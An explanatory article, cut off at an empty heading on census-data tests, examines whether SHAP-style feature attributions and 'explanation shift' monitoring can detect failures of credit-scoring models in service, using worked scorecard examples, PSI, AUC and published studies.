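# Can explanation methods detect or prevent failures of credit models in use?

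## Credit models in service and what explanations report

Credit scoring uses statistical models to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. Lenders have automated this judgement for decades, mostly with logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about the applicant. A growing number of banks now use machine-learning models, which can find more complicated patterns and predict default more accurately, but nobody can tell how these models work just by reading them. Explanation methods analyse a finished model of this kind to identify which facts about an applicant raised or lowered a prediction. Lenders use these explanations to check new models before launch and to give declined applicants reasons for the decision.

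A credit model that passed every check at launch can still fail two years later because the applicants or the economy has changed, or because the model relied from the start on something it should not have. Whether explanations can help lenders detect such failures early is a newer question, and the answer depends on how a lending model works from day to day and what lenders already do to detect problems.

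### From application to outcome

A lender first turns each application into a row of numbers called features. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit drew up with several large banks, lists the usual features for models that use credit bureau records: payment history, share of available credit in use, length of credit history, mix of accounts, and recent borrowing.

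Take an invented scorecard with two features. Utilisation is the share of available credit that the applicant already uses, and the other feature counts payments missed in the past year:

$$\text{log-odds of default} = -4 + 2 \times \text{utilisation} + 0.8 \times \text{missed payments}$$

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and they can be converted into a probability. An applicant who uses 60% of her credit and has missed no payments gets log-odds of −2.8, a predicted default probability of 5.7%. A second applicant, who uses 90% of his credit and has missed two payments, gets −0.6, or 35.4%. A lender with a 10% cut-off would approve only the first applicant.

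Real lending policies are often less abrupt than a single cutoff. Many lenders convert probabilities into scores, where a higher score means a safer applicant. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600 and looks more closely at applicants in between. Banks train an underwriting model on one batch of past loans, and its weights do not change until developers launch a new version.

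A lender has to wait about a year to learn whether an applicant was a good risk, because default usually means three missed payments within twelve months, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for small and medium-sized British lenders, puts the usual wait for application scorecards at 12 to 18 months. Because of this outcome delay, a model that went wrong in January may go on approving loans for a year before the first complete set of results comes in. Fair4All Finance suggests counting borrowers who fall two payments behind within six months. This halves the wait, but the lender has to assume that these early missed payments rise and fall with defaults.

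The second applicant got no loan, so he has nothing to repay or default on, and the lender will not find out whether the refusal was a mistake. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. Of those borrowers, 66% went bad, meaning they were in arrears for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the applicants Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way. Most lenders can measure only the second rate, because they lend only to applicants their model scored well.

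### How a model in service fails

The simplest thing that can go wrong is that the mix of applicants changes. A lender might start advertising on a price-comparison site and attract younger customers with short credit histories. This change in the distribution of the features is called *applicant shift*. It may do no harm. Fair4All Finance points out that a new product can push many applicants into one score range while the model still ranks them as well as before.

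In *relationship shift*, applicants can look the same as before, but the same features now carry a different risk. After a wave of layoffs, borrowers with 60% utilisation and a clean record might default twice as often as borrowers with the same profile did the year before. FinRegLab cites the pandemic as the kind of event in which a model's performance can deteriorate rapidly. A recession often brings both shifts at once, because it changes who needs to borrow and who can repay.

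A *broken data feed* changes people's recorded data when the people themselves haven't changed. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners that dates back to 2007, describes banks that did not report customers' credit limits to the bureaus. The scoring model might then use the customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit. Someone who owes $900 on a $3,000 limit has a utilisation of 30%. If her highest past balance was $1,000, her utilisation becomes 90%, and her predicted odds of default on the scorecard above more than triple. In a subtler case from Du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender enters the market and looks up the whole population for a marketing campaign, which adds a credit enquiry to every file. Any scorecard that gives worse scores for recent enquiries then rates everybody as riskier.

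The fourth failure, *unexpected reliance*, is present from the first day. The model depends on a feature that its builders did not intend it to use or would not defend. For example, the training data may contain a field that collections staff fill in only once a borrower is in trouble. The model will predict past defaults very well using this field, but the field is always blank for new applicants. FinRegLab calls this leakage and recommends searching for such fields before launch. A model can also rely on a data error or on a proxy, such as a brand of phone that stands in for age. Proxies are harder to catch because they may keep predicting well for years.

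Finally, a lender can misuse a sound model, for instance by running a credit-card scorecard on small-business loan applications. The FDIC tells examiners to expect banks to use each model only for its intended purpose or retest it for any new purpose.

### The ordinary monitors

Lenders already monitor models for these failures. Fair4All Finance groups the usual checks into measures of stability, discrimination (how well the model ranks people by risk) and accuracy. Only the stability checks work without data on outcomes.

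The standard stability measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst divides a feature, or the final score, into groups and compares the share of applicants in each group now, $P_j$, with the share $q_j$ when the model was built:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j} (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

A group whose share has not changed adds nothing. Growth and shrinkage both add a positive amount, so movements in opposite directions cannot cancel within one feature. Here is a small invented case for utilisation:

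| Utilisation | Share at development | Share this month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.60) = 0.102 |
| 30% to 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 70% | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2.00) = 0.139 |
| PSI | | | 0.241 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The table therefore shows a small change, although the share of heavy credit users has doubled. Du Pisanie and colleagues criticize these fixed thresholds because they don't depend on the number of applicants in the sample or the number of groups the analyst chose. Chance alone can produce a sizeable PSI when there are few applicants and many groups, while a value well under 0.1 can reflect a real change when there are hundreds of thousands of applicants. The PSI also becomes infinite if a group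 empties out completely.

The PSI's more serious limits arise because it measures only changes in a distribution. A real change in applicants and a broken data feed both shift the distribution, so someone has to investigate which occurred. If every applicant's true risk doubled while the mix of applicants stayed the same, the PSI would be zero.

Detecting that requires knowing which borrowers defaulted and which repaid. The common measure of how well a model ranks borrowers is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose a model predicted risks of 30% and 8% for two borrowers who defaulted, and 2%, 5% and 10% for three who repaid. It ranked five of the six pairs of a defaulter and a repayer correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. Guessing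 gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Lenders often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus one.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual default rates. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5%. After twelve months the lender counts the defaults, expecting about five if the model is well calibrated. A small difference from five is only weak evidence of poor calibration. With 100 loans, the count would fall below two or above eight about one time in ten even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

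A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If a recession doubles everyone's risk, the ranking of applicants stays the same and the AUC may not change, but the calibration is badly off and the lender loses money. A model that gave every applicant the same 5% risk of default could match the overall default rate exactly and still have an AUC of 0.5.

Missing outcomes distort these figures as well as delaying them. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from accepted loans alone, the estimate typically differed from the value on Monedo's randomly approved loans by about 0.12, a big error given that a model trained on the accepted loans had a true AUC of about 0.80. They cut the error to about 0.01 by including the declined applicants, assigning them random provisional outcomes based on the lender's earlier risk scores, and averaging over many draws. This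 works well if the earlier scores were reasonable, but it doesn't shorten the delay, because the accepted loans still need time to mature.

For most of the first year, then, a lender has the PSI, some early arrears, and not much else.

### Attributions and the Shapley value

The two-feature scorecard needs little explanation because its weights are visible. A typical machine-learning model is harder to explain because it adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, and the effect of one feature can depend on several others or even change direction. FinRegLab notes that such models often assign higher risk to both very low and very high utilisation than to moderate use, a pattern that a single weight could not represent.

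An attribution is a number for how much one feature moved one prediction away from the average prediction. The most used family of attribution methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the features are the team and the prediction is the winnings. Write $v(S)$ for the prediction one would expect knowing only the features in the set $S$. The attribution of feature $i$, in a model with $M$ features, is

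$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when one learns feature $i$ after learning those in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the formula averages the change from learning $i$ over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

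Suppose the average applicant in the reference data has a utilisation of 40% and 0.25 missed payments, which gives average log-odds of −3.0, and that the two features are independent. Learning the declined applicant's utilisation of 90% moves the expected log-odds from −3.0 to −2.0, and then learning of his two missed payments moves them to −0.6. In the other order, the missed payments move them from −3.0 to −1.6 and utilisation moves them from −1.6 to −0.6. In both orders utilisation contributes 1.0 and missed payments 1.4, which add up to the difference of 2.4 between his predicted log-odds and the average. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models of this kind, which is to multiply the feature's weight by its distance from the mean. This gives 2 × (0.90 − 0.40) for utilisation and 0.8 × (2 − 0.25) for missed payments.

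The order in which features are added matters when the model is not a plain sum, for example after converting log-odds to probabilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example replaces any unknown feature with its average. Adding utilisation first raises the probability from 4.7% to 11.9%, or 7.2 points. Adding it after missed payments raises the probability from 16.8% to 35.4%, or 18.6 points. Utilisation's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 12.9 points, and missed payments get the remaining 17.8.

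The argument for Shapley values over other attribution schemes is a proof that only they satisfy four conditions. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists them. The attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Two features that contribute equally in every combination must get equal amounts, and a feature that never changes the prediction must get zero. If a model is the sum of two smaller ones, its attributions must be the sum of theirs. The first condition is also useful in daily work, because an analyst can total the attributions of several related features, such as four different counts of late card payments, and report them as one.

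However, the proof does not specify what to assume about the features not yet revealed when computing $v(S)$, and this choice matters for anyone who wants to know what a model relies on. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two approaches. The first fills in the unrevealed features from the whole population, ignoring correlations, and the second fills them in from people who resemble the applicant on the features already known. The second approach can give an attribution to a feature the model does not use. For example, body mass index received an attribution in a mortality model that did not include it, because it correlates with waist circumference, which the model did use.

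Chen and colleagues also tried both versions on a logistic regression that predicted default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them with their population averages, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the first version's ranking. This favours the first version for questions about a particular model, but that version ignores correlations, so it tests the model on combinations of features that no real applicant has.

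Research on credit models also uses explanation methods other than SHAP. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered copies of one applicant and fits a small linear model to the predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among all applicants and measures how much worse the model performs, which requires known outcomes. A partial dependence plot sets a feature to the same value for everyone, averages the predictions, and repeats this across the feature's range to draw a curve.

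### One decision and the whole model

SHAP and LIME explain individual predictions. The attributions of 1.0 and 1.4 are for one declined applicant, and an applicant with a different record would get different ones. A lender needs explanations of individual predictions to produce reason codes, the standard phrases it uses to tell applicants why it declined them.

Monitoring requires a view of the whole model, which analysts usually get from SHAP by averaging attributions over many applicants. In the scorecard, the utilisation attributions average to zero across the reference population because those for people above the mean cancel those for people below it, so analysts usually average absolute values instead. Even then, a feature that determines the outcome for a few hundred people and has no effect on everyone else will look unimportant. Permutation importance and partial dependence summarise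 the whole population from the start, and can also hide the feature's effect on those few hundred people.

Averaged or not, SHAP values require only the model and the applicants' features, so a lender can compute them on the day an application arrives, a year or more before it learns whether the loan was good. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes using them to monitor for explanation shift, a change in the distribution of a fixed model's attributions. The PSI is available just as early and is far simpler, but it treats a feature that drives every decision the same as one the model barely uses. Attributions distinguish between the two, which is their most obvious potential advantage over the PSI before outcomes arrive.

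## What a change in explanations can show in theory

What a lender can learn from a change in attributions depends on what goes into calculating them. Some limits follow from how attributions are defined alone, so better software or more data will not remove them.

### A definition of explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, gave the idea its formal definition. Two of them worked at Schufa, the German credit bureau. Write $f$ for a fixed model and $S(f, x)$ for applicant $x$'s list of attributions, one number per feature. Explanation shift occurs when the lists for new applicants follow a different distribution from the lists for reference data:

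$$S(f, X_{\text{new}}) \not\sim S(f, X_{\text{ref}})$$

The size of the shift can be measured by pooling the old and new lists of attributions and training a second model to predict which set each list came from. An AUC near 0.5 means the second model cannot separate the two sets. The further the AUC rises above 0.5, the larger the shift.

A change in the distribution of predictions always implies explanation shift. Attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference average, so if their joint distribution stayed the same, the distribution of predictions would too.

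The joint distribution of attributions can differ between two groups even when each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both. Mougan's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, gives an example in which a model predicts $x_1 - x_2$ and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one group the two features are always equal, so every prediction is 0. In the other they always differ, so every prediction is 1 or −1. Each feature is still evenly split between 0 and 1 in both groups, so its attributions have the same distribution in both. An analyst who checked the attributions one feature at a time would find no difference between the groups, even though their predictions never coincide.

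The converse fails, because attributions can change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. Mougan and colleagues use a model that adds two independent features, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. In the reference data $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is uniform between 1 and 2. In the new data the features swap ranges. The model is linear with weights of 1, so each attribution is the feature's distance from its reference mean, which is 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$:

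| | Reference data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of $x_1$, or $x_1 - 0.5$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Attribution of $x_2$, or $x_2 - 1.5$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| Prediction | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The predictions have a triangular distribution between 1 and 3 with a peak at 2, not the uniform distribution the paper describes, because many pairs of values add up to about 2 and very few add up to nearly 1 or 3. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the distribution is the same before and after the swap. A monitor of the score alone would detect no change, although both attributions have moved completely out of their old ranges.

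This result requires the analyst to keep the old reference. If the analyst recomputed the means from the new data, they would subtract 1.5 from $x_1$ and 0.5 from $x_2$, and both attributions would return to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Refreshing the reference data for each monthly report can therefore hide the shift that the report is meant to show.

A PSI on the features would also have caught the swap, so the example shows an advantage only over monitoring scores. The advantage of monitoring attributions over monitoring features is that a feature the model does not use raises no alarm, however far it shifts. This is usually welcome, but such a feature can still matter for repayment. If a lender's model does not use applicants' industry, and the lender starts to attract workers from an industry that is about to collapse, the attributions will stay the same while defaults rise.

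### Why a pure relationship shift leaves attributions unchanged

The last example illustrates a general limit. An attribution depends only on the model, the applicant's features and the reference data. If the lender keeps the model and reference data fixed, a pure relationship shift cannot change the distribution of attributions, because it changes applicants' risk but not the distribution of their features. Random sampling in a SHAP program adds noise to the attributions, but that noise carries no information about defaults.

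Suppose a model uses a single feature, whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. The half of applicants who missed none get a predicted default probability of 2%, and the other half get 8%. The average is 5%, so the feature's attribution is −3 percentage points for the first half and +3 for the second. Then a recession doubles everyone's true risk, to 4% and 16%, while the mix of applicants stays the same. The predictions and attributions don't change, and the PSI is zero. Out of 1,000 loans, the model predicts 50 defaults, but 100 occur. The AUC, calculated once the outcomes are known, even rises slightly, from 0.658 to 0.667.

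In the reverse case, the true default rates stay at 2% and 8%, but a new advertising channel changes the mix of applicants to 20% with a clean record and 80% with a missed payment. The PSI is 0.42, a substantial change by convention, and the average attribution rises from zero to 1.8 points. The model now predicts 68 defaults per 1,000 loans, and 68 occur. The lender may want to know that it is attracting riskier customers, but the model's predictions are still accurate.

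| What changed | PSI | Average attribution | Predicted defaults per 1,000 | Actual defaults per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Mix of applicants | 0.42 | +1.8 points | 68 | 68 |
| Risk of each applicant | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 0.42 | +1.8 points | 68 | 136 |

Before outcomes arrive, a lender has only the PSI, the attributions and the predicted defaults. If the mix of applicants stays the same, these are identical whether nothing has changed or everyone's risk has doubled. If the mix changes, they are identical whether the model is still calibrated or losses are twice what it predicted. The lender can therefore tell from the presence or absence of an alarm whether the applicants have changed, but not whether the predicted default rates are still right.

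A monthly chart of feature importance, measured as the average absolute attribution, would stay flat and hide even the change in mix, because every applicant in this example has an absolute attribution of 3 points.

A test on real loans follows the same pattern. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) artificially altered data on 1.37 million LendingClub loans covering eleven years. Altering the features raised the feature PSI by up to 1.84 and the score PSI by up to 0.92. Altering only the relationship between features and outcomes did not change the PSI or the other outcome-free monitors at all in any period. This result confirms the logic and is not a finding about the loans, since a statistic cannot respond to data it does not use. Solozobov did not track attributions, but they use the same inputs as the monitors he tracked.

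Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of *Explanation Shift*, wrote that their method can neither detect a relationship shift nor predict a loss of performance. They offer a way to find out how a change in the data interacts with a model, which is a narrower aim than finding out whether the model is failing.

### Bringing outcomes back in

To avoid the limit, a lender has to drop one of the three premises. It can drop the premise that outcomes play no part by using a loss attribution, which divides up the model's error instead of its prediction. The Shapley formula is the same as for an ordinary attribution, but $v(S)$ is now the model's error when it has only the features in $S$.

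For the same one-feature model, the error on each loan is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. Without the feature, the model predicts the average of 5% for everyone, and its total squared error over 1,000 loans is 47.5. With the feature, the total is 46.6, so the feature has a loss attribution of −0.9, meaning that it reduces the error.

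Now suppose missed payments stop predicting anything, perhaps because a payment system failed and marked thousands of reliable customers as late. Both groups now default at 5%. The lender still gets the 50 defaults per 1,000 it predicted, and the ordinary attributions are still −3 and +3 points. But the total error is now 48.4 with the feature and 47.5 without it. The loss attribution has changed from −0.9 to +0.9, which identifies the feature as one that now increases the error.

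A loss attribution is easy to misread on its own, though. If everyone's risk doubles, the error without the feature rises from 47.5 to 92.5, and the feature's loss attribution goes from −0.9 to −2.7. The feature seems more useful, and in a sense it is, because the gap in risk between the two groups has widened. But the increase in error comes from the part that no feature explains, so the lender also has to monitor the total error.

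Loss attributions require loan outcomes, which Solozobov says take 12 to 36 months to arrive in consumer credit. By then, the lender can detect a doubling of risk without attributions. Among 400 matured loans, for example, it would expect about 20 defaults and find about 40, more than four standard deviations above the expected number. Loss attributions can then help locate the fault, but like every measure that needs outcomes, they cover only approved applicants.

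In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate lost accuracy without waiting for outcomes. Their method matches each new case to the old case it most probably resembled before the shift, estimates how much the model's error has grown, and divides that estimate among the features using Shapley values. This improves on ordinary attribution when the harm comes through the features, as with a faulty sensor or a broken data feed. In a pure relationship shift, however, the new applicants look just like the old ones, so the method has no feature shift to which it could attribute the lost accuracy.

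A lender can also retrain the model on recent outcomes instead of keeping it fixed. Mougan's thesis includes an example in which two features exchange their effects on the outcome while the distributions of the features, outcomes and predictions all stay the same. A model trained on the old outcomes and one trained on the new outcomes have different attributions, and the thesis presents comparing these attributions as a way to detect a relationship shift. This works only because the second model learned from the new outcomes, so it involves the same delay as any other method that uses outcomes.

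Retraining also makes the attributions harder to compare. Suppose the old scorecard has a weight of 2 on utilisation and the average applicant uses 40% of her credit. An applicant who uses 60% gets an attribution of 2 × 0.20 = 0.4. The new scorecard has a weight of 3, but the average applicant now uses 50%, so the same applicant gets 3 × 0.10 = 0.3. Her attribution has fallen by a quarter even though the weight on utilisation has risen by half. To isolate the change in the model, the lender can run both versions on the same applicants with the same reference data. With the old average of 40% as the reference, her attributions are 0.4 and 0.6. To isolate the change in applicants, the lender can run one version on both batches.

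### Which version of SHAP

The two ways of filling in unrevealed features respond differently when correlations change. Chen and colleagues call the version that ignores correlations interventional and the version that uses them observational. The observational version is often called conditional SHAP.

In a linear model, a feature's interventional attribution depends only on that feature's weight, value and reference mean. If two features become more correlated but their individual distributions stay the same, the distribution of each attribution also stays the same, so checking one feature at a time will not detect the change.

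Conditional SHAP is different. Let both features have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, and let their correlation be $\rho$. For normally distributed features, working through both orders of revealing them gives

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = x_2 + \frac{\rho}{2}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Suppose an applicant's utilisation is two standard deviations above average and her missed payments are average. If the two features are uncorrelated, her attributions are 2 for utilisation and 0 for missed payments. If their correlation is 0.6, the attributions are 2.6 and −0.6, because someone with her utilisation would be expected to have more missed payments than average, so an average record counts in her favour. The total is 2 in both cases.

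Mougan and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that attributions can reveal changes that checks on individual features miss. In their example, the old correlation is zero and they compute the conditional expectations from the new data. If they had kept the old reference, $\rho$ in the formula would have stayed at zero and the two versions of SHAP would have given the same answer. If the features were already correlated, as credit features usually are, conditional attributions can change even with a fixed reference, because each attribution then depends on both features.

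The two interventional SHAP attributions are exactly as correlated as the features, so a detector that examines them jointly can find the change if it is flexible enough. A plain logistic regression on the two attributions would fail here because neither average has moved. A lender might not need attributions at all in this case, because the standard deviation of the log-odds would go from 1.41 to 1.79, which a PSI on the score could pick up.

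The blind spot is also narrower for models with interacting features. If a model multiplies two features with means of zero, each feature's interventional attribution is half of the product, and the average product depends on the correlation between the two features. Mougan's thesis reports that separate tests on each feature's attributions, taken from a boosted-tree model of such a product, detected a correlation of only 0.2.

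### What an attribution reveals about the model

The argument so far has assumed that attributions at least describe the model correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an applicant's attributions alone can fail to show how the model behaves near that applicant, for example whether slightly higher utilisation would raise the predicted risk or leave it unchanged.

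An attribution compares an applicant with the average of the reference population, and that comparison need not match what would happen if she changed slightly. For example, take two hypothetical models that use only credit utilisation and have an average prediction of 5%, and an applicant who uses 60% of her credit. The first model predicts 8% for everybody between 50% and 70% utilisation, so her attribution is +3 points, even though cutting her utilisation to 50% would not change her prediction. The second model predicts 3% at 50% utilisation, 5% at 60% and 7% at 70%, so her attribution is zero, even though her prediction is quite sensitive to her utilisation.

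The theorem generalises this to any method whose attributions add up to the prediction minus the average and which, in a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, treats each of those functions separately. SHAP qualifies. Take two competing claims about the model near one applicant, and any rule for choosing between them on the basis of her attributions. Let the sensitivity and specificity of the rule be its worst-case chances of choosing correctly when one or the other claim is true. Then

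$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes the model elsewhere until the average takes the required value, so any local behaviour can occur with any attribution.

This is a worst-case result. It requires part of the reference population to lie outside the neighbourhood in question, which is nearly always true. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to allow the bending. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, so the attributions of a plain scorecard do reveal its behaviour. The proof covers interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but have not proved one.

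To test whether real models resemble the theorem's worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular data sets, including one about credit approval, and three image data sets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Judgments based on SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, simpler local methods such as LIME sometimes did much better. The results are worrying for anyone who reads individual SHAP values as advice to applicants, but they come from small networks, and lenders mostly apply SHAP to boosted trees.

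Correlated features cause problems for attributions even when the function is very simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result that needs only one group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to whole groups of features can avoid the problem.

These results are less of a problem for monitoring than they might seem, because they concern one applicant's attributions and a monitor has thousands. In the model with the zero attribution, applicants at 50% and 70% utilisation get −2 and +2 points, and a plot of all the attributions would show the slope. A shift in explanations also still proves that the inputs have changed, provided the model and the reference are fixed. The theorems do affect how to interpret that shift. If utilisation's attributions have grown, the applicants have changed, and the fixed model is no more sensitive to utilisation than before.

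A lender can test whether its model depends on a feature more directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a lender can determine this with enough such queries, provided there is a limit on how sharply predictions can change. If each random query has a one in ten chance of revealing the dependence, the lender has a 90% chance of finding it within 22 queries. The number of queries needed grows quickly when many features have to change together. In their example with ten features, it is about 20,000, which is still feasible for a lender that can run its own model at will.

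### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, worked out when a statistic, built from attributions or anything else, can be used to estimate a model's accuracy before the outcomes arrive. Without restrictions on the model, even an analyst who knows everything about the old features and outcomes and about the new features can determine its accuracy on the new data only if her assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relationship between features and outcomes. Determining the accuracy is then as hard as identifying the best possible model for the new population.

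They illustrate the problem with two assumptions that fit the same data, and the illustration also works for the one-feature lender. Suppose the share of applicants with a missed payment rises from 50% to 52%. If this is pure applicant shift, applicants without a missed payment still default at a rate of 2% and those with one at 8%, so the overall default rate rises from 5% to 5.1%. The other possibility is label shift, in which default has become more common but defaulters and repayers each look as they always did. In the old data, 80% of defaulters and 48% of repayers had a missed payment, so defaulters must now make up 11.3% of applicants for the overall share with a missed payment to reach 52%.

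So the same small shift in one feature, with a PSI of 0.0016, is consistent with both a healthy portfolio and one whose default rate has more than doubled. The new applications can't be used to tell which is the case. A credit officer who reads about layoffs may have a firm opinion, but it is based on information from outside the applications.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method, which estimates accuracy from the share of predictions made with high confidence. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that it must fail for some kinds of shift. For the lender whose applicants' risks doubled, it would return the old accuracy, because every prediction is the same as before.

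Each assumption that would make detection possible has a drawback. If the lender assumes pure applicant shift, and the new applicants resemble people it has lent to before, it can reweight its old outcomes to match the new mix. For the move from 50/50 to 20/80, it would count each old clean record 0.4 times and each old missed payment 1.6 times, and get the correct 6.8%. But this assumption rules out relationship shift, which the lender most needs to detect. If the lender assumes label shift, it can do a similar calculation with weights on the outcomes. Decker and colleagues mention that accuracy can also be estimated from the model's own probabilities if they are well calibrated on the new data, but in lending it is usually uncertain whether they are.

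*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that new features alone can determine the new relationship between features and outcomes under weaker assumptions: the shift belongs to a restricted family, each outcome still occurs, and the feature profiles of the outcome groups are distinct enough that none is a mixture of the others. These assumptions allow some changes in the features of defaulters and repayers. But the lender has to justify the restricted family on other grounds, since it cannot confirm that assumption from data without outcomes.

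The assumption most relevant to monitoring attributions is that relationship shifts rarely occur without a change in borrowers' data. In a downturn, people may use more of their credit and miss more payments at the same time as each level of utilisation becomes riskier. If past downturns followed that pattern, a lender could treat a change in the attributions as an early sign of trouble. This inference is only as reliable as the historical link, which the lender can check only for periods whose outcomes it already has.

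## Experiments on detecting drift with explanations

If a lender keeps its model and reference data fixed, a change in the distribution of attributions proves that the applicants' data has changed. Experiments can show how small a change a monitor can detect, how often it raises false alarms, and whether its alarms coincide with worse predictions. Most researchers have tested only the first.

### How the detector works

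Mougan and colleagues turned the definition of explanation shift into a test that a lender could run every month. The analyst sets aside some old applications before training the lending model. She doesn't use the training data for the comparison because the model fits it unusually closely, which could show a difference even if nothing had changed. Later she computes attributions for the set-aside applications and a batch of new ones, and labels each applicant's list of attributions as old or new. She then trains a second model, usually a logistic regression, to predict the label from half of these lists, and measures its AUC on the other half.

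This AUC measures how well the second model can tell new applicants from old ones, not how well the lending model ranks borrowers. A value of 0.5 indicates no difference between new and old applicants. If the AUC is clearly higher, the analyst inspects the second model's coefficients to find which features' attributions separate the two groups.

How far the AUC must rise above 0.5 to indicate a shift depends on the number of applicants. With 100 old and 100 new applicants in the half used for measurement, the AUC would fall between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of cases by chance alone. With 10,000 of each, the range narrows to between 0.49 and 0.51. An AUC of 0.55 could therefore be noise at a small lender but strong evidence of a shift at a large one.

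The test needs attributions for thousands of applicants, which used to be impractical because the Shapley formula covers every subset of features. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found a faster method for calculating exact attributions for models built from decision trees. The method's running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the trees' depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, it takes roughly 80,000 steps per applicant, while the direct calculation with 50 features covers about a quadrillion subsets.

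### Tests on synthetic data

The best-known result for explanation shift comes from a test with two made-up features. Mougan and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model to predict the product of the two features, which were uncorrelated in the old data. They then drew 50,000 old and 50,000 new cases, with a correlation of 0.2 between the features in the new ones. They compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

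| What they compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| First feature | 0.33 |
| Second feature | 0.60 |
| Attributions of the first feature | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| Attributions of the second feature | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The tests on single features could not detect the drift, because neither feature's own distribution had changed. The tiny p-values for the attributions mostly reflect the size of the samples. They imply that the largest gap between the old and new distributions was only about 8 percentage points, which would give a p-value of about 0.25 in two batches of 200. Simply monitoring the average prediction would also have detected the drift, because it rises from 0 to about 0.2, or some thirty standard errors in samples this large.

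In a second test, the researchers added a third feature that had no bearing on the outcome and shifted it by one standard deviation. The KS test on the inputs detected the shift, but the model's predictions and attributions did not change. For a lender that only wants to know about changes that affect its model, the KS test raised a false alarm.

A third test compared the detector with more alternatives. The model predicted the product of two features plus a third, and the researchers raised the correlation between the first two in steps. A classifier trained on attributions distinguished old from new data better than one trained on predictions. This makes sense because the prediction combines the product with the unrelated third feature, while the attributions list their contributions separately. The detector's coefficients also correctly identified the first two features as the source of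 the change.

Mougan's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, repeats this test against seven other monitors and measures how closely some of them followed the rising correlation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line match, the KS test on the inputs scored 0.01, while a plain measure of distance between the old and new predictions scored 0.97. The thesis ranks explanation shift higher, but its advantage over the prediction-distance monitor, which needs no attributions, is at most 0.03.

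All of these tests measured whether a monitor detected a change in the data, not whether the model's predictions had become less accurate.

### Tests on census data

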